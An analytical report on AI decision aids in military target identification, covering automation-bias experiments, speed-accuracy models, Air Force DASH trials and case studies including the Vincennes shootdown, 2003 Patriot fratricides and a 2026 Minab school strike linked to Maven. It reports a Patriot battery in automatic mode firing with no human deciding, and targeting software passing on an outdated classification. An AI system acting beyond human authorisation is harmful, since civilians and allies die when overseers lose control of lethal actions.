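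Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one would also be unable to tell good advice from bad. This hypothesis fits the results for faces and coloured dots.

All 106 experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so more tasks will now resemble the hotel reviews, where giving a person the final decision makes the answers worse. This alone doesn't justify removing the person, because the experiments hardly ever involved an enemy trying to fool the software, and armed forces may have legal and ethical reasons to keep someone in charge whatever the effect on accuracy. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person received the AI's answer and then made the whole judgement again. Dividing the work might work better,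 for example if the software found vehicles and the analyst worked out whose they were. Only three of the experiments used a fixed division like this, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

### Confidence scores, explanations and judging first

Confidence scores showed no clear benefit in these experiments, though in theory they should help operators judge when to trust the aid, because a label alone does not distinguish a clear case from a close one. In their first experiment, Bartlett and McCarley showed the strength of the aid's evidence as a number, and in their second they showed only the label. The gain in d′ was 0.48 with the number and 0.55 without it, which is no real difference. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, a later paper by Bartlett and McCarley, varied how the aid presented its cues and found no effect on how much operators depended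 on it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from confidence scores across their experiments.

Bartlett and McCarley list half a dozen earlier studies in which people did better with graded warnings than with plain ones, and two that found no such benefit. So a score may help in some tasks. But the scores in the dot experiments were well calibrated, and people still did no better with them. Scores from an overconfident vehicle detector would give operators less information.

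Explanations have a mixed record too. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose between two plans after automation recommended one. Information about the automation's reasoning helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice, but information about its confidence did not. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* used a task closer to target identification, modelled on finding hostile ships on a naval radar screen. Aids that directed people's attention were useful, but transparency did not improve performance. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on average.

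Having an explanation may matter less than what it lets the operator check. If the software marks four axles as the reason for labelling a vehicle a launcher, she can count the axles, but if it reports that the shape matched its training data, she can only decide whether to believe it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs get people to verify the output themselves.

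Another proposal is to have the operator judge before seeing the advice, but this helps less than one might hope. Participants in the simulated drone mission had already committed to an answer when they saw the advice, and they still changed it in most disagreements. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2006 study in which people depended on an aid about equally whether its cue came before or after the picture. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports an experiment in which 20 people looked for rare cancers using computer marks. Correct marks raised their d′ and wrong marks lowered it, but it made little overall difference whether the marks appeared automatically or in a "confirm" condition.

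Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that push people to think for themselves reduced overtrust. Such measures include having people deliberate before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. Nobody has yet shown that they work for trained operators identifying targets.

Having the operator judge first is also useful even if it changes nobody's mind, because it records what she thought before the software influenced her. In an exercise with known answers, staff could use those records to estimate *a*, *b* and how often she and the aid make the same mistake. If she sees the aid's label first, staff can't separate her errors from the aid's.

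### Shared errors and the loop

Teams do very well when their members make different errors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models had made of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone because people and AI made systematically different errors, which cancelled out. The system combined their separate answers, whereas most decision aids show one partner's answer to the other, who then decides.

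Working with a machine can also make an operator's errors more like the machine's. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had classified images with a biased aid kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also extended the bias to images that were an even mixture of the two categories. An analyst who has spent six months with a detector that mistakes long loads for missiles may start to make the same mistake. She will then agree with the detector more often, but her agreement will be a weaker check on its errors.

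Neither version of the OODA loop represents how much an operator relies on a machine's advice. In Boyd's sketch, the software's label reaches the analyst as outside information, just as the video does, and during orientation she interprets both in the light of her experience. The sketch can therefore account for cadets who pay more attention to an adviser with a good test record. But it doesn't specify how much weight the analyst gives the label relative to the video. The diagram is the same for an analyst who copies a 93 per cent accurate aid, one who half ignores it and one who weighs it perfectly, although their accuracy differs by several percentage points.

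Shared error is harder to add to the loop because it is a relation between two sources of evidence, not a property of any one stage or arrow. Blaha's paired loops for the operator and the machine come closer because they show both sources. But a team with independent errors and a best d′ of 2.5 could have the same loops and arrows as a team whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 and whose best d′ is 2.08. A defender of the loop could fairly reply that Boyd was explaining how to beat an opponent, not how to weigh a second opinion. A designer could write the correlation beside the drawing, but would have to measure it in experiments where the analyst and the software judge the same vehicles separately.

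## Does a faster loop lead to better identification?

Working faster improves identification when it gives people fresher evidence or removes wasted effort, but worsens it when people save time by settling for weaker evidence. Timing alone does not show which has happened, and nearly all the published results on speed come from trials of tasks other than identification.

### The case for speed

A faster loop gives staff a better chance of hitting a target that moves. Suppose missile launchers stay in one place for an hour on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a launcher is still where a drone filmed it *t* minutes ago is then e^(−t/60). Staff who cut the delay from 45 minutes to 15 raise that chance from 47 to 78 per cent.

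Speed can also improve identification. An analyst who has a suspicion about a truck while it is still on screen can ask the drone's crew for another angle. Ten minutes later, the truck may be in a barn, where the drone can't see it.

Sometimes the opponent will act first. If a ship's crew detect a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, they have about 83 seconds before it hits, so an identification that takes 90 seconds is too late even if it is perfect.

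American officials make broader claims. According to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, the goal is "to enable human decisions at machine speed". In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said that AI can speed up commanders' decisions and improve their "quality and accuracy", according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center.

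These arguments are strongest for moving objects and incoming weapons, and weak for a listed site such as the one at Minab.

### Agent Network and the DASH trials

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (DOW), launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents will not select or strike targets autonomously. It promises "faster identification and results" and rigorous testing, but gives no figure for how often the agents identify things correctly.

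That figure may be hard to get. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme who called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not amount to control if AI leaves people less time to intervene.

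The US Air Force has published more numbers, from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks building and testing tools with the officers who would use them. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

| Trial | What the software did | Speed | Quality |
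|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommended what to do about an "entity", from attack to rescue | Decision time fell seven-fold | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to an identified target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drew up courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
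| MASH, May 2026 | Categorised entities, matched forces to them and drew up courses of action | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions against targets and drew up courses of action | No figure | No figure |

None of the published accounts gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for identification. In DASH 2 the problem began with "an identified target", so a tool that chose a suitable missile for that target would have scored well even if the identification was wrong.

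The first trial had the clearest design. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The human-machine teams decided faster, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone. But everyone did the unaided scenario first, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

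In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one company's output. Someone has to check the solutions because not all of them were viable, according to Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the trial. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he cites a heat-seeking weapon proposed for a cloudy day.

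DASH 3 is the best evidence that software can be both faster and better. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the figures of 97 per cent for the best tool and 48 per cent for the officers. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The officers also faced unfamiliar problems with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the winning company had reformatted all the briefing material for its tool. Even so, a gap of 49 points is large, and officers in a real war would also meet unfamiliar problems under pressure. But drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that forces can carry out.

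MASH came closest to testing identification, because one of its tools had to "identify and categorize potential entities", but the results in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) concern speed and the number of options. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said analysis was still going on. The tools for July's trial went back to producing courses of action and what the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) calls "target action recommendations". In the same article, Henley says the trial showed human-machine teams can speed up the kill chain, but gives no measurements.

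The Air Force could measure identification accuracy with little extra work. Its staff write the scenarios, so they already know which simulated trucks are launchers. They would only have to record how each team identified each truck, with and without the software.

### Daniels's objection

Owen Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021) that thinking about AI through the loop encourages officials to judge it by speed. They tend to give too little thought, in his view, to the quality of decisions or the performance of the human-machine team.

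He objects to the loop as a framework for three reasons. Talk of "outpacing" an adversary's loop implies that the adversary thinks as we do and has similar information. A side can also go through its own loop so quickly that its actions no longer relate to what the adversary is doing, when waiting for the right moment would have been better. Finally, the loop may not suit large organisations, where many people work at different paces and depend on each other, and where pressure to act quickly can make a bad observation do more damage.

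The point about timing applies well to identification. Suppose analysts suspect that a truck is carrying missile parts. They could nominate it as a target within a minute, or they could follow it for an hour to see whether it stops at a depot or a market. Following it is slower but may be far more informative, although it is risky if the truck could fire in the meantime.

Daniels also worries that focusing too much on speed narrows the search for uses of AI. He wants armed forces to look at logistics, maintenance and personnel, where good data exist and no enemy is feeding the software false information. His 2021 remarks on the limits of image recognition carry less weight now, but his argument about what to measure doesn't depend on them.

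Daniels criticises the popular version of the loop, not Boyd's own, but officials use the popular version when they promise options within seconds. A defender of speed could reply that speed and quality need not conflict, as DASH 3 suggests for planning. Daniels offers no experiment in which an emphasis on speed made identifications worse. His main evidence of harm is a 2020 wargame about escalation between states, run by the research organisation RAND.

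### Two ways to decide faster

Whether speed and accuracy conflict depends on where the speed comes from. Simpson and colleagues list "exit criteria", or rules for when to stop, among the things missing from Boyd's loop. Psychologists' mathematical model of quick decisions, called *evidence accumulation* or the drift-diffusion model, does include such a rule.

Suppose an analyst keeps a running total of the evidence about a truck. The total starts at zero, rises when a detail suggests a launcher and falls when one suggests a lorry. If the truck is a launcher, the total rises on average by *v* per unit of time, and if it is a lorry, the total falls by *v*. This average rate, the *drift*, is higher when the evidence is better. Random noise also pushes the total up and down, with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The analyst says "launcher" when the total reaches +*a* and "lorry" when it reaches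 −*a*, so these *bounds* set how much evidence she needs before she decides.

If launchers and lorries are equally common, a total of *x* makes the odds of a launcher e^(2vx) to 1. When she stops at +*a*, the odds that she is right are therefore e^(2va) to 1, which gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

The average time follows from the accuracy. For a launcher, her total ends at +*a* when she is right and −*a* when she is wrong, so its average final value is *a* × (2 × accuracy − 1), which equals *a*·tanh(*va*). (The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1.) Since the total climbs at an average rate of *v*, she needs on average

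mean time = (a/v) · tanh(va)

By symmetry, both formulas hold for lorries too.

| Drift (*v*) | Bound (*a*) | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |

In the first row, the analyst takes 0.76 and is right 88 per cent of the time. If her commander tells her to hurry and she halves her standard of proof, her time falls to 0.23 and her accuracy to 73 per cent. If she also gets a better camera that doubles the drift, her time falls to 0.19 and her accuracy returns to 88 per cent. With the better camera and her original standard, she is both faster and more accurate than in the first row. Better evidence and a lower standard of proof both shorten the loop, but only the lower standard reduces accuracy. An observer who timed her at 0.23 or 0.19 would have little idea whether she had the better camera.

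Lowering the standard can look like success because the analyst makes more correct judgements in the same time. With *v* = 1 and *a* = 1, an analyst who always has another vehicle waiting makes about 1.2 correct judgements and 0.16 wrong ones per unit of time. With *a* = 0.5, she makes about 3.2 correct judgements and 1.2 wrong ones, which is nearly three times as many correct judgements but over seven times as many mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether her judgement leads to a closer look or to a strike.

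Expectation also speeds up some decisions. Suppose an analyst who has been warned about launchers starts her total at +0.5 instead of zero, with *v* = 1 and *a* = 1. She recognises a launcher in 0.44 units of time and finds 97 per cent of them instead of 88, but she also calls 36 per cent of lorries launchers, up from 12. This starting point would be right if launchers outnumbered lorries by about 2.7 to 1. In Boyd's terms, her orientation has made her quicker, but whether it has improved her identifications depends on whether the warning was true.

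Software can also save time without changing the evidence or the standard. If an analyst spends 30 minutes collecting images and reports and 10 minutes judging them, a tool that collects them instantly cuts the total from 40 minutes to 10. This is the most convincing argument for tools like Maven, whose founding director said analysts had spent nearly all their time assembling data. The argument holds only if the tool leaves out nothing important.

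Researchers developed the model for simple choices that take seconds. It assumes that useful evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate, which is often untrue in targeting. Ten more minutes of video of a parked truck may show nothing new. A good decoy makes the drift point towards the wrong answer, so waiting for more of the same evidence increases errors. With a drift of 1 in that direction, raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 raises the analyst's error rate from 73 to 88 per cent. She needs a different kind of evidence, such as a heat image showing that the "launcher" has no engine.

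### Ten minutes for each candidate

The model describes one analyst and one truck, but a headquarters has to divide limited working hours among all the vehicles its software flags.

Suppose software flags 600 possible launchers a day and the staff have 100 analyst-hours to check them, an average of 10 minutes per candidate. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the analysts can either check half the candidates properly or rush all of them.

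Suppose that 60 of the 600 are launchers and that a proper check is right 88 per cent of the time. By the formulas above, an analyst with a drift of 1 has to lower her bound from 1 to about 0.66 to halve her average time, and she is then right 79 per cent of the time.

| What the staff do | Launchers found, of 60 | Harmless vehicles called launchers, of 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Check 300 properly and drop the rest | 26 | 32 |
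| Check 300 properly and accept the software's label for the rest | 56 | 302 |
| Rush all 600 | 47 | 114 |
| Check all 600 properly, with a tool that halves the time needed | 53 | 64 |

Accepting the unchecked labels finds the most launchers, so a headquarters that counted only targets found would choose it, but it also treats 302 harmless vehicles as launchers. Tired analysts can produce the same result without anyone choosing it, if automation bias leads them to approve labels without checking them. Dropping the unchecked half is safest for the people in the harmless vehicles, but it leaves the enemy with 34 launchers.

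The staff could also let candidates wait. The queue would then grow by 300 a day and reach 900 candidates after three days, which is three days' work. Most of the launchers would have moved by then, so the analysts would be carefully checking vehicles that had already left.

In this example, a tool that halves the time needed for a proper check lets analysts find more launchers than they would by rushing, and nearly halves the number of harmless vehicles they call launchers. But if another tool then flags 1,200 candidates a day instead of 600, the analysts again have only half the time they need. Faster detection improves identification only if the capacity to check grows with it. A claim that software delivers options "within seconds" describes how fast candidates arrive, not how many the staff can check.

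### Loops as oscillators

Some military researchers model the contest between loops with equations. The simplest approach adds up the time each stage takes. Lu, Ma and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, do this in a simulation of two tank forces, and base the times for judging and deciding on the number of tanks on each side. When Red has 500 tanks and Blue has 400, Red's time value is 0.4 and Blue's is 0.7. Lu, Ma and Wang acknowledge that a side that misjudges a threat will decide wrongly, but their formula for loop time has no term for this error.

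*Boyd-Kuramoto* models are more elaborate. The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto devised equations for oscillators that influence each other's rhythm, such as fireflies that come to flash together. In the military version, each person is an oscillator, and an angle gives their position in the OODA loop, so that 360 degrees is one complete loop. In the basic two-sided model, the position βᵢ of person *i* on the Blue side changes as

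dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(βᵢ − βⱼ) − ζ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ sin(βᵢ − ρⱼ − φ)

The first term, ωᵢ, is the speed at which this person would go through the loop alone. The second term pulls them into step with colleagues, where Bᵢⱼ shows who is linked to whom within Blue and σ is the strength of the pull. The third term covers the effect of the enemy. In it, ρⱼ is the position of person *j* on the Red side, Mᵢⱼ shows which Blue and Red people affect each other, ζ is the strength of that effect, and φ is the lead Blue wants over Red. Red has a matching equation, with its own desired lead.

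With one person on each side and a Red who ignores Blue, the gap between them, α = β − ρ, changes as

dα/dt = (ω_Blue − ω_Red) − ζ sin(α − φ)

If both have the same natural speed, the gap settles at φ. With φ at 90 degrees and four stages of equal length, Blue settles one stage ahead and is acting while Red is still deciding. If Blue's natural speed exceeds Red's by more than ζ, the gap never settles and Blue repeatedly laps Red. The model therefore gives "getting inside" an opponent's loop a precise meaning. Boyd never gave it one. A researcher can use the model to ask how a different staff structure would affect the outcome.

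*Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020) adds a third population to the model, Green, which deals with Blue through leaders and with Red through its more numerous tactical members. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) combines the oscillators with Lanchester's equations, a classic model of combat in which each side's losses depend on the other's strength.

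*Adversarial decision strategies* explains that the Kuramoto model appeals largely because its variables are cyclic, and lists Endsley's situation awareness as another process it could represent besides Boyd's OODA loop. A good fit between the model and data would therefore be weak evidence for Boyd's four stages in particular.

The basic equation also treats every trip round the loop as equally good. An analyst who mistakes a milk lorry for a launcher advances by the same angle as one who identifies it correctly. If her colleagues then adopt her mistake, the second term reflects only that the team is synchronised. A modeller could account for quality, for instance by making each person's speed depend on the bound *a*, so that faster people made more errors. The errors would also need consequences in the model, such as missiles fired at lorries.

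Adding misidentification would take a bigger change. Before running the model, the researcher must label every person as Blue, Green or Red, and those labels are always correct. The equation has no term for Blue mistaking one of Green's people for one of Red's.

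## What do wartime misidentifications show about the loop?

An investigator who explains a mistaken attack with the OODA loop has to say which stage went wrong. Naming a stage is useful if investigators with the same evidence usually name the same one, and if knowing the stage helps them find something to fix. Three cases allow a rough test: an airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988, two allied aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003, and a girls' school at Minab, in southern Iran, that missiles hit on 28 February 2026.

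### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reported the same summer.

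According to the inquiry, the ship's sensors correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along an air route and transmitting a civilian code. It was above 12,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles. Yet men in the combat information center reported that it was descending and gaining speed, and the captain, Will Rogers, believed it was an F-14 fighter.

The display made the first mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. An operator could read it as a number on a small panel, but to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to compare successive numbers in his head during a gun battle.

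The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 largely because one operator briefly read a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. To query an aircraft, he had to place a marker over it on his screen, and the inquiry found that he left the marker over the airfield while the airliner flew away. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

The crew did check the aircraft's identity. They sent warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, but the airliner could not receive the military one, and its pilots did not respond on the civil one. A sailor looked through the airline schedules but failed to match the aircraft to its flight, which had left 27 minutes late. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat.

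Orientation explains much of why the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14. Intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas. Fourteen months earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, which had not fired at the approaching aircraft. The inquiry suggested that, under stress, some of the *Vincennes* crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". This closely matches Boyd's idea that orientation steers observation, which the four-step loop leaves out.

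Two investigators could reasonably disagree about which stage failed. One might blame observation, citing the false altitude reports, and ask for a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. The other might blame orientation, citing the crew's expectations, and ask for more training under stress. Both remedies are sensible, and Boyd's sketch gives no reason to prefer either because it does not clearly separate observation from orientation.

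The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat, partly because his crew detected no radar emissions from it. He may have been oriented differently because he wasn't in a gunfight, as a defender of the sketch could argue, but the sketch would have fitted just as well if both captains had fired.

Another possible cause does not belong to any stage of the loop. Both ships had given the airliner a track number. The shared data system kept the number from *Sides* and later reused the cruiser's original number for an American aircraft far away. In a 1992 thesis for the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway argued that Rogers may have asked about the old number and received the height and speed of the wrong aircraft. If she is right, the operator accurately described an aircraft that was descending, and the error arose because Rogers did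 not know the number had been reassigned.

### Two allied aircraft in 2003

Patriot batteries defended American and allied forces against missiles during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 one of them shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004.

The battery's radar showed an aircraft descending towards it, and the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators therefore saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide what to do. They queried the aircraft with their friend-or-foe equipment and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's own equipment had lost power without warning its crew.

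Much of what went wrong happened before that minute began. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to have, so a wide range of flight paths could trigger the label. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which left the operators without the wider air picture. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on handling false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. A slower loop would have given the operators better evidence, but waiting would have put their lives at risk if the target had been a missile.

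Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. One battery was in automatic mode and fired once its launchers were ready.

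Apparently nobody in this sequence decided to shoot at that track, although somebody had selected automatic mode and somebody later decided to make the launchers ready. Boyd's path of implicit guidance and control also skips the decision, but it relies on a trained person's experience, not on a switch left in automatic. An investigator could call the error one of action, because the launchers fired when nobody intended them to, or one of orientation, because the officer misunderstood what his system would do.

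The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control and a better picture of the surrounding air traffic. It also compared about 41,000 allied flights with nine ballistic missile attacks on the areas that Patriots defended. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,000. But Patriots engaged all nine missiles, so two of the eleven objects they fired at in these engagements were allied aircraft. No stage of the loop includes the ratio of friends to enemies in the sky, which largely determines how likely an alarm is to be correct.

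### What the database held at Minab

The school at Minab had stood for years on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so nobody had to identify it within a minute.

On 11 March 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry, citing people briefed on it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had sent Central Command outdated data that marked the school building as a military target, and officers there used it to create the strike coordinates. Yet satellite images showed that the old watchtowers had gone. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

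Accounts from the same day disagree about how the target list described the building. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story, one person familiar with the strike said the building was listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. Missing a correctly identified depot would be an aiming error, not a misidentification. Later reporting supports the view that the list entry was mistaken, but it does not explain the reference to a factory.

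Each site in the DIA's database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. For the school, this was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person quoted in the same story. Officers should also check old entries against recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. So three organisations could have caught the mistake, and each might have assumed that another had checked the entry.

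According to a June 2026 Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, one analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them. The analyst used a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

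Senator Tim Kaine raised the note in a letter to the defense secretary on 24 July. Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list and wrote that it "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He relied on public reporting, so the letter doesn't independently confirm the story.

### Warnings and time pressure

On 7 July CNN reported that the software in which staff prepare targets had repeatedly issued alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials had bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, adds that analysts could not update everything before the war began. Cohen wrote in mid-July in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders were rushing to provide targets, and that two sources thought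 the bypass had directly contributed to the strike. All these sources are anonymous. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about the report.

If the accounts are right, officers had about seven years to correct the entry between the analyst's note and the last review, which usually takes place a day or two before a strike. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone also requested the optional vetting of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

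There may have been one more chance to reassess the target, between missiles. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in Just Security, reports that after the first hit the school's principal moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned their parents, and that the second missile struck that room. But a father waiting outside told the Washington Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. Nobody could have reassessed the target that quickly, though somebody might have looked at the result of the first hit if several minutes passed.

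The pressure on staff came from the number of targets. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which Just Security describes as ten times what they could process before Maven.

Total death counts range from 157 to 182, and every count includes many children. Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, cite an Iranian ambassador who said 150 students were killed. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths in March, and Iranian officials then spoke of at least 175. By July, Iranian state media put the total at 182, including 168 children and 14 adults. A United Nations mission later counted 157.

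### What part did Maven play?

In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti reported on 18 March that former officers and people familiar with the campaign also blamed human analysts. He argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because even an internet search could have found the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

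Bloomberg later reported a larger role for the software, saying that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this is not a finding of the inquiry.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have recommended the site because the DIA's entry described it as military, in which case people made the original error and the software passed it on, perhaps with a priority and coordinates attached. Just Security warns that such a system may have "laundered" the old classification by making it look like fresh analysis. Albergotti's claim would then need qualifying, since AI that compares satellite pictures might well have spotted the playground, but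 AI that ranks database entries would not normally look for one.

"Recommended" is also ambiguous. Maven may have proposed the site, moved it up an existing list, or only displayed it among the options. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven suggested and prioritised targets for the campaign, but also that American planners had been building lists of Iranian targets for decades. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the system's records for this site.

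### An inquiry that nobody has published

The military's inquiry could settle some of this, but its findings were still unpublished in late October. According to lawmakers, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a demand for their release on 13 July. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

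Cohen also reports that the first two phases of the assessment that normally follows a strike took about a week and established that the US had hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third phase, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third phase, but one of the sources said the two could have run at the same time.

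The same sources said that Central Command had restricted access to what the inquiry learned from interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid further mistakes. Boyd's loop describes this failure well, because the results of an action should return to the people who will act next. If the sources are right, the inquiry's findings reached only a handful of officers.

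The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets.

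These changes address the right problem, since a map or a business listing could have contradicted the entry for the school. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so the wrong entry will remain for the next planner unless a person fixes it. More flags also won't help if commanders can dismiss them as they reportedly dismissed the earlier alerts.

### Would another approval have helped?

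Oliverio reported that witnesses warned Congress on 16 September that human approval may not amount to control. The hearing appears to be the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions.

Minab supports their warning, though the shortage of time is only part of the reason. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the mistake. Suppose five reviewers each have a one-in-five chance of missing that a building has become a school. If they check independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but if they all read only the same folder, five reviews will catch no more mistakes than one.

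Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July on a bill before Congress that would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The principle is good, but the check might not have saved the school, because the DIA's database is a non-AI source and an officer who consulted it would have found the target confirmed. To catch such an error, the bill would have to require a source that is recent and independent of the one the software used. It also exempts missile defence, so it would not cover a system like the Patriot.

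### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Individual cases cannot show whether software makes misidentification more common. Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, and found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of Maven.

US forces brought Maven to Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

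The military has not disclosed how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outside researchers can compare harm before and after the software arrived, but not between strikes with and without it. Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes grew.

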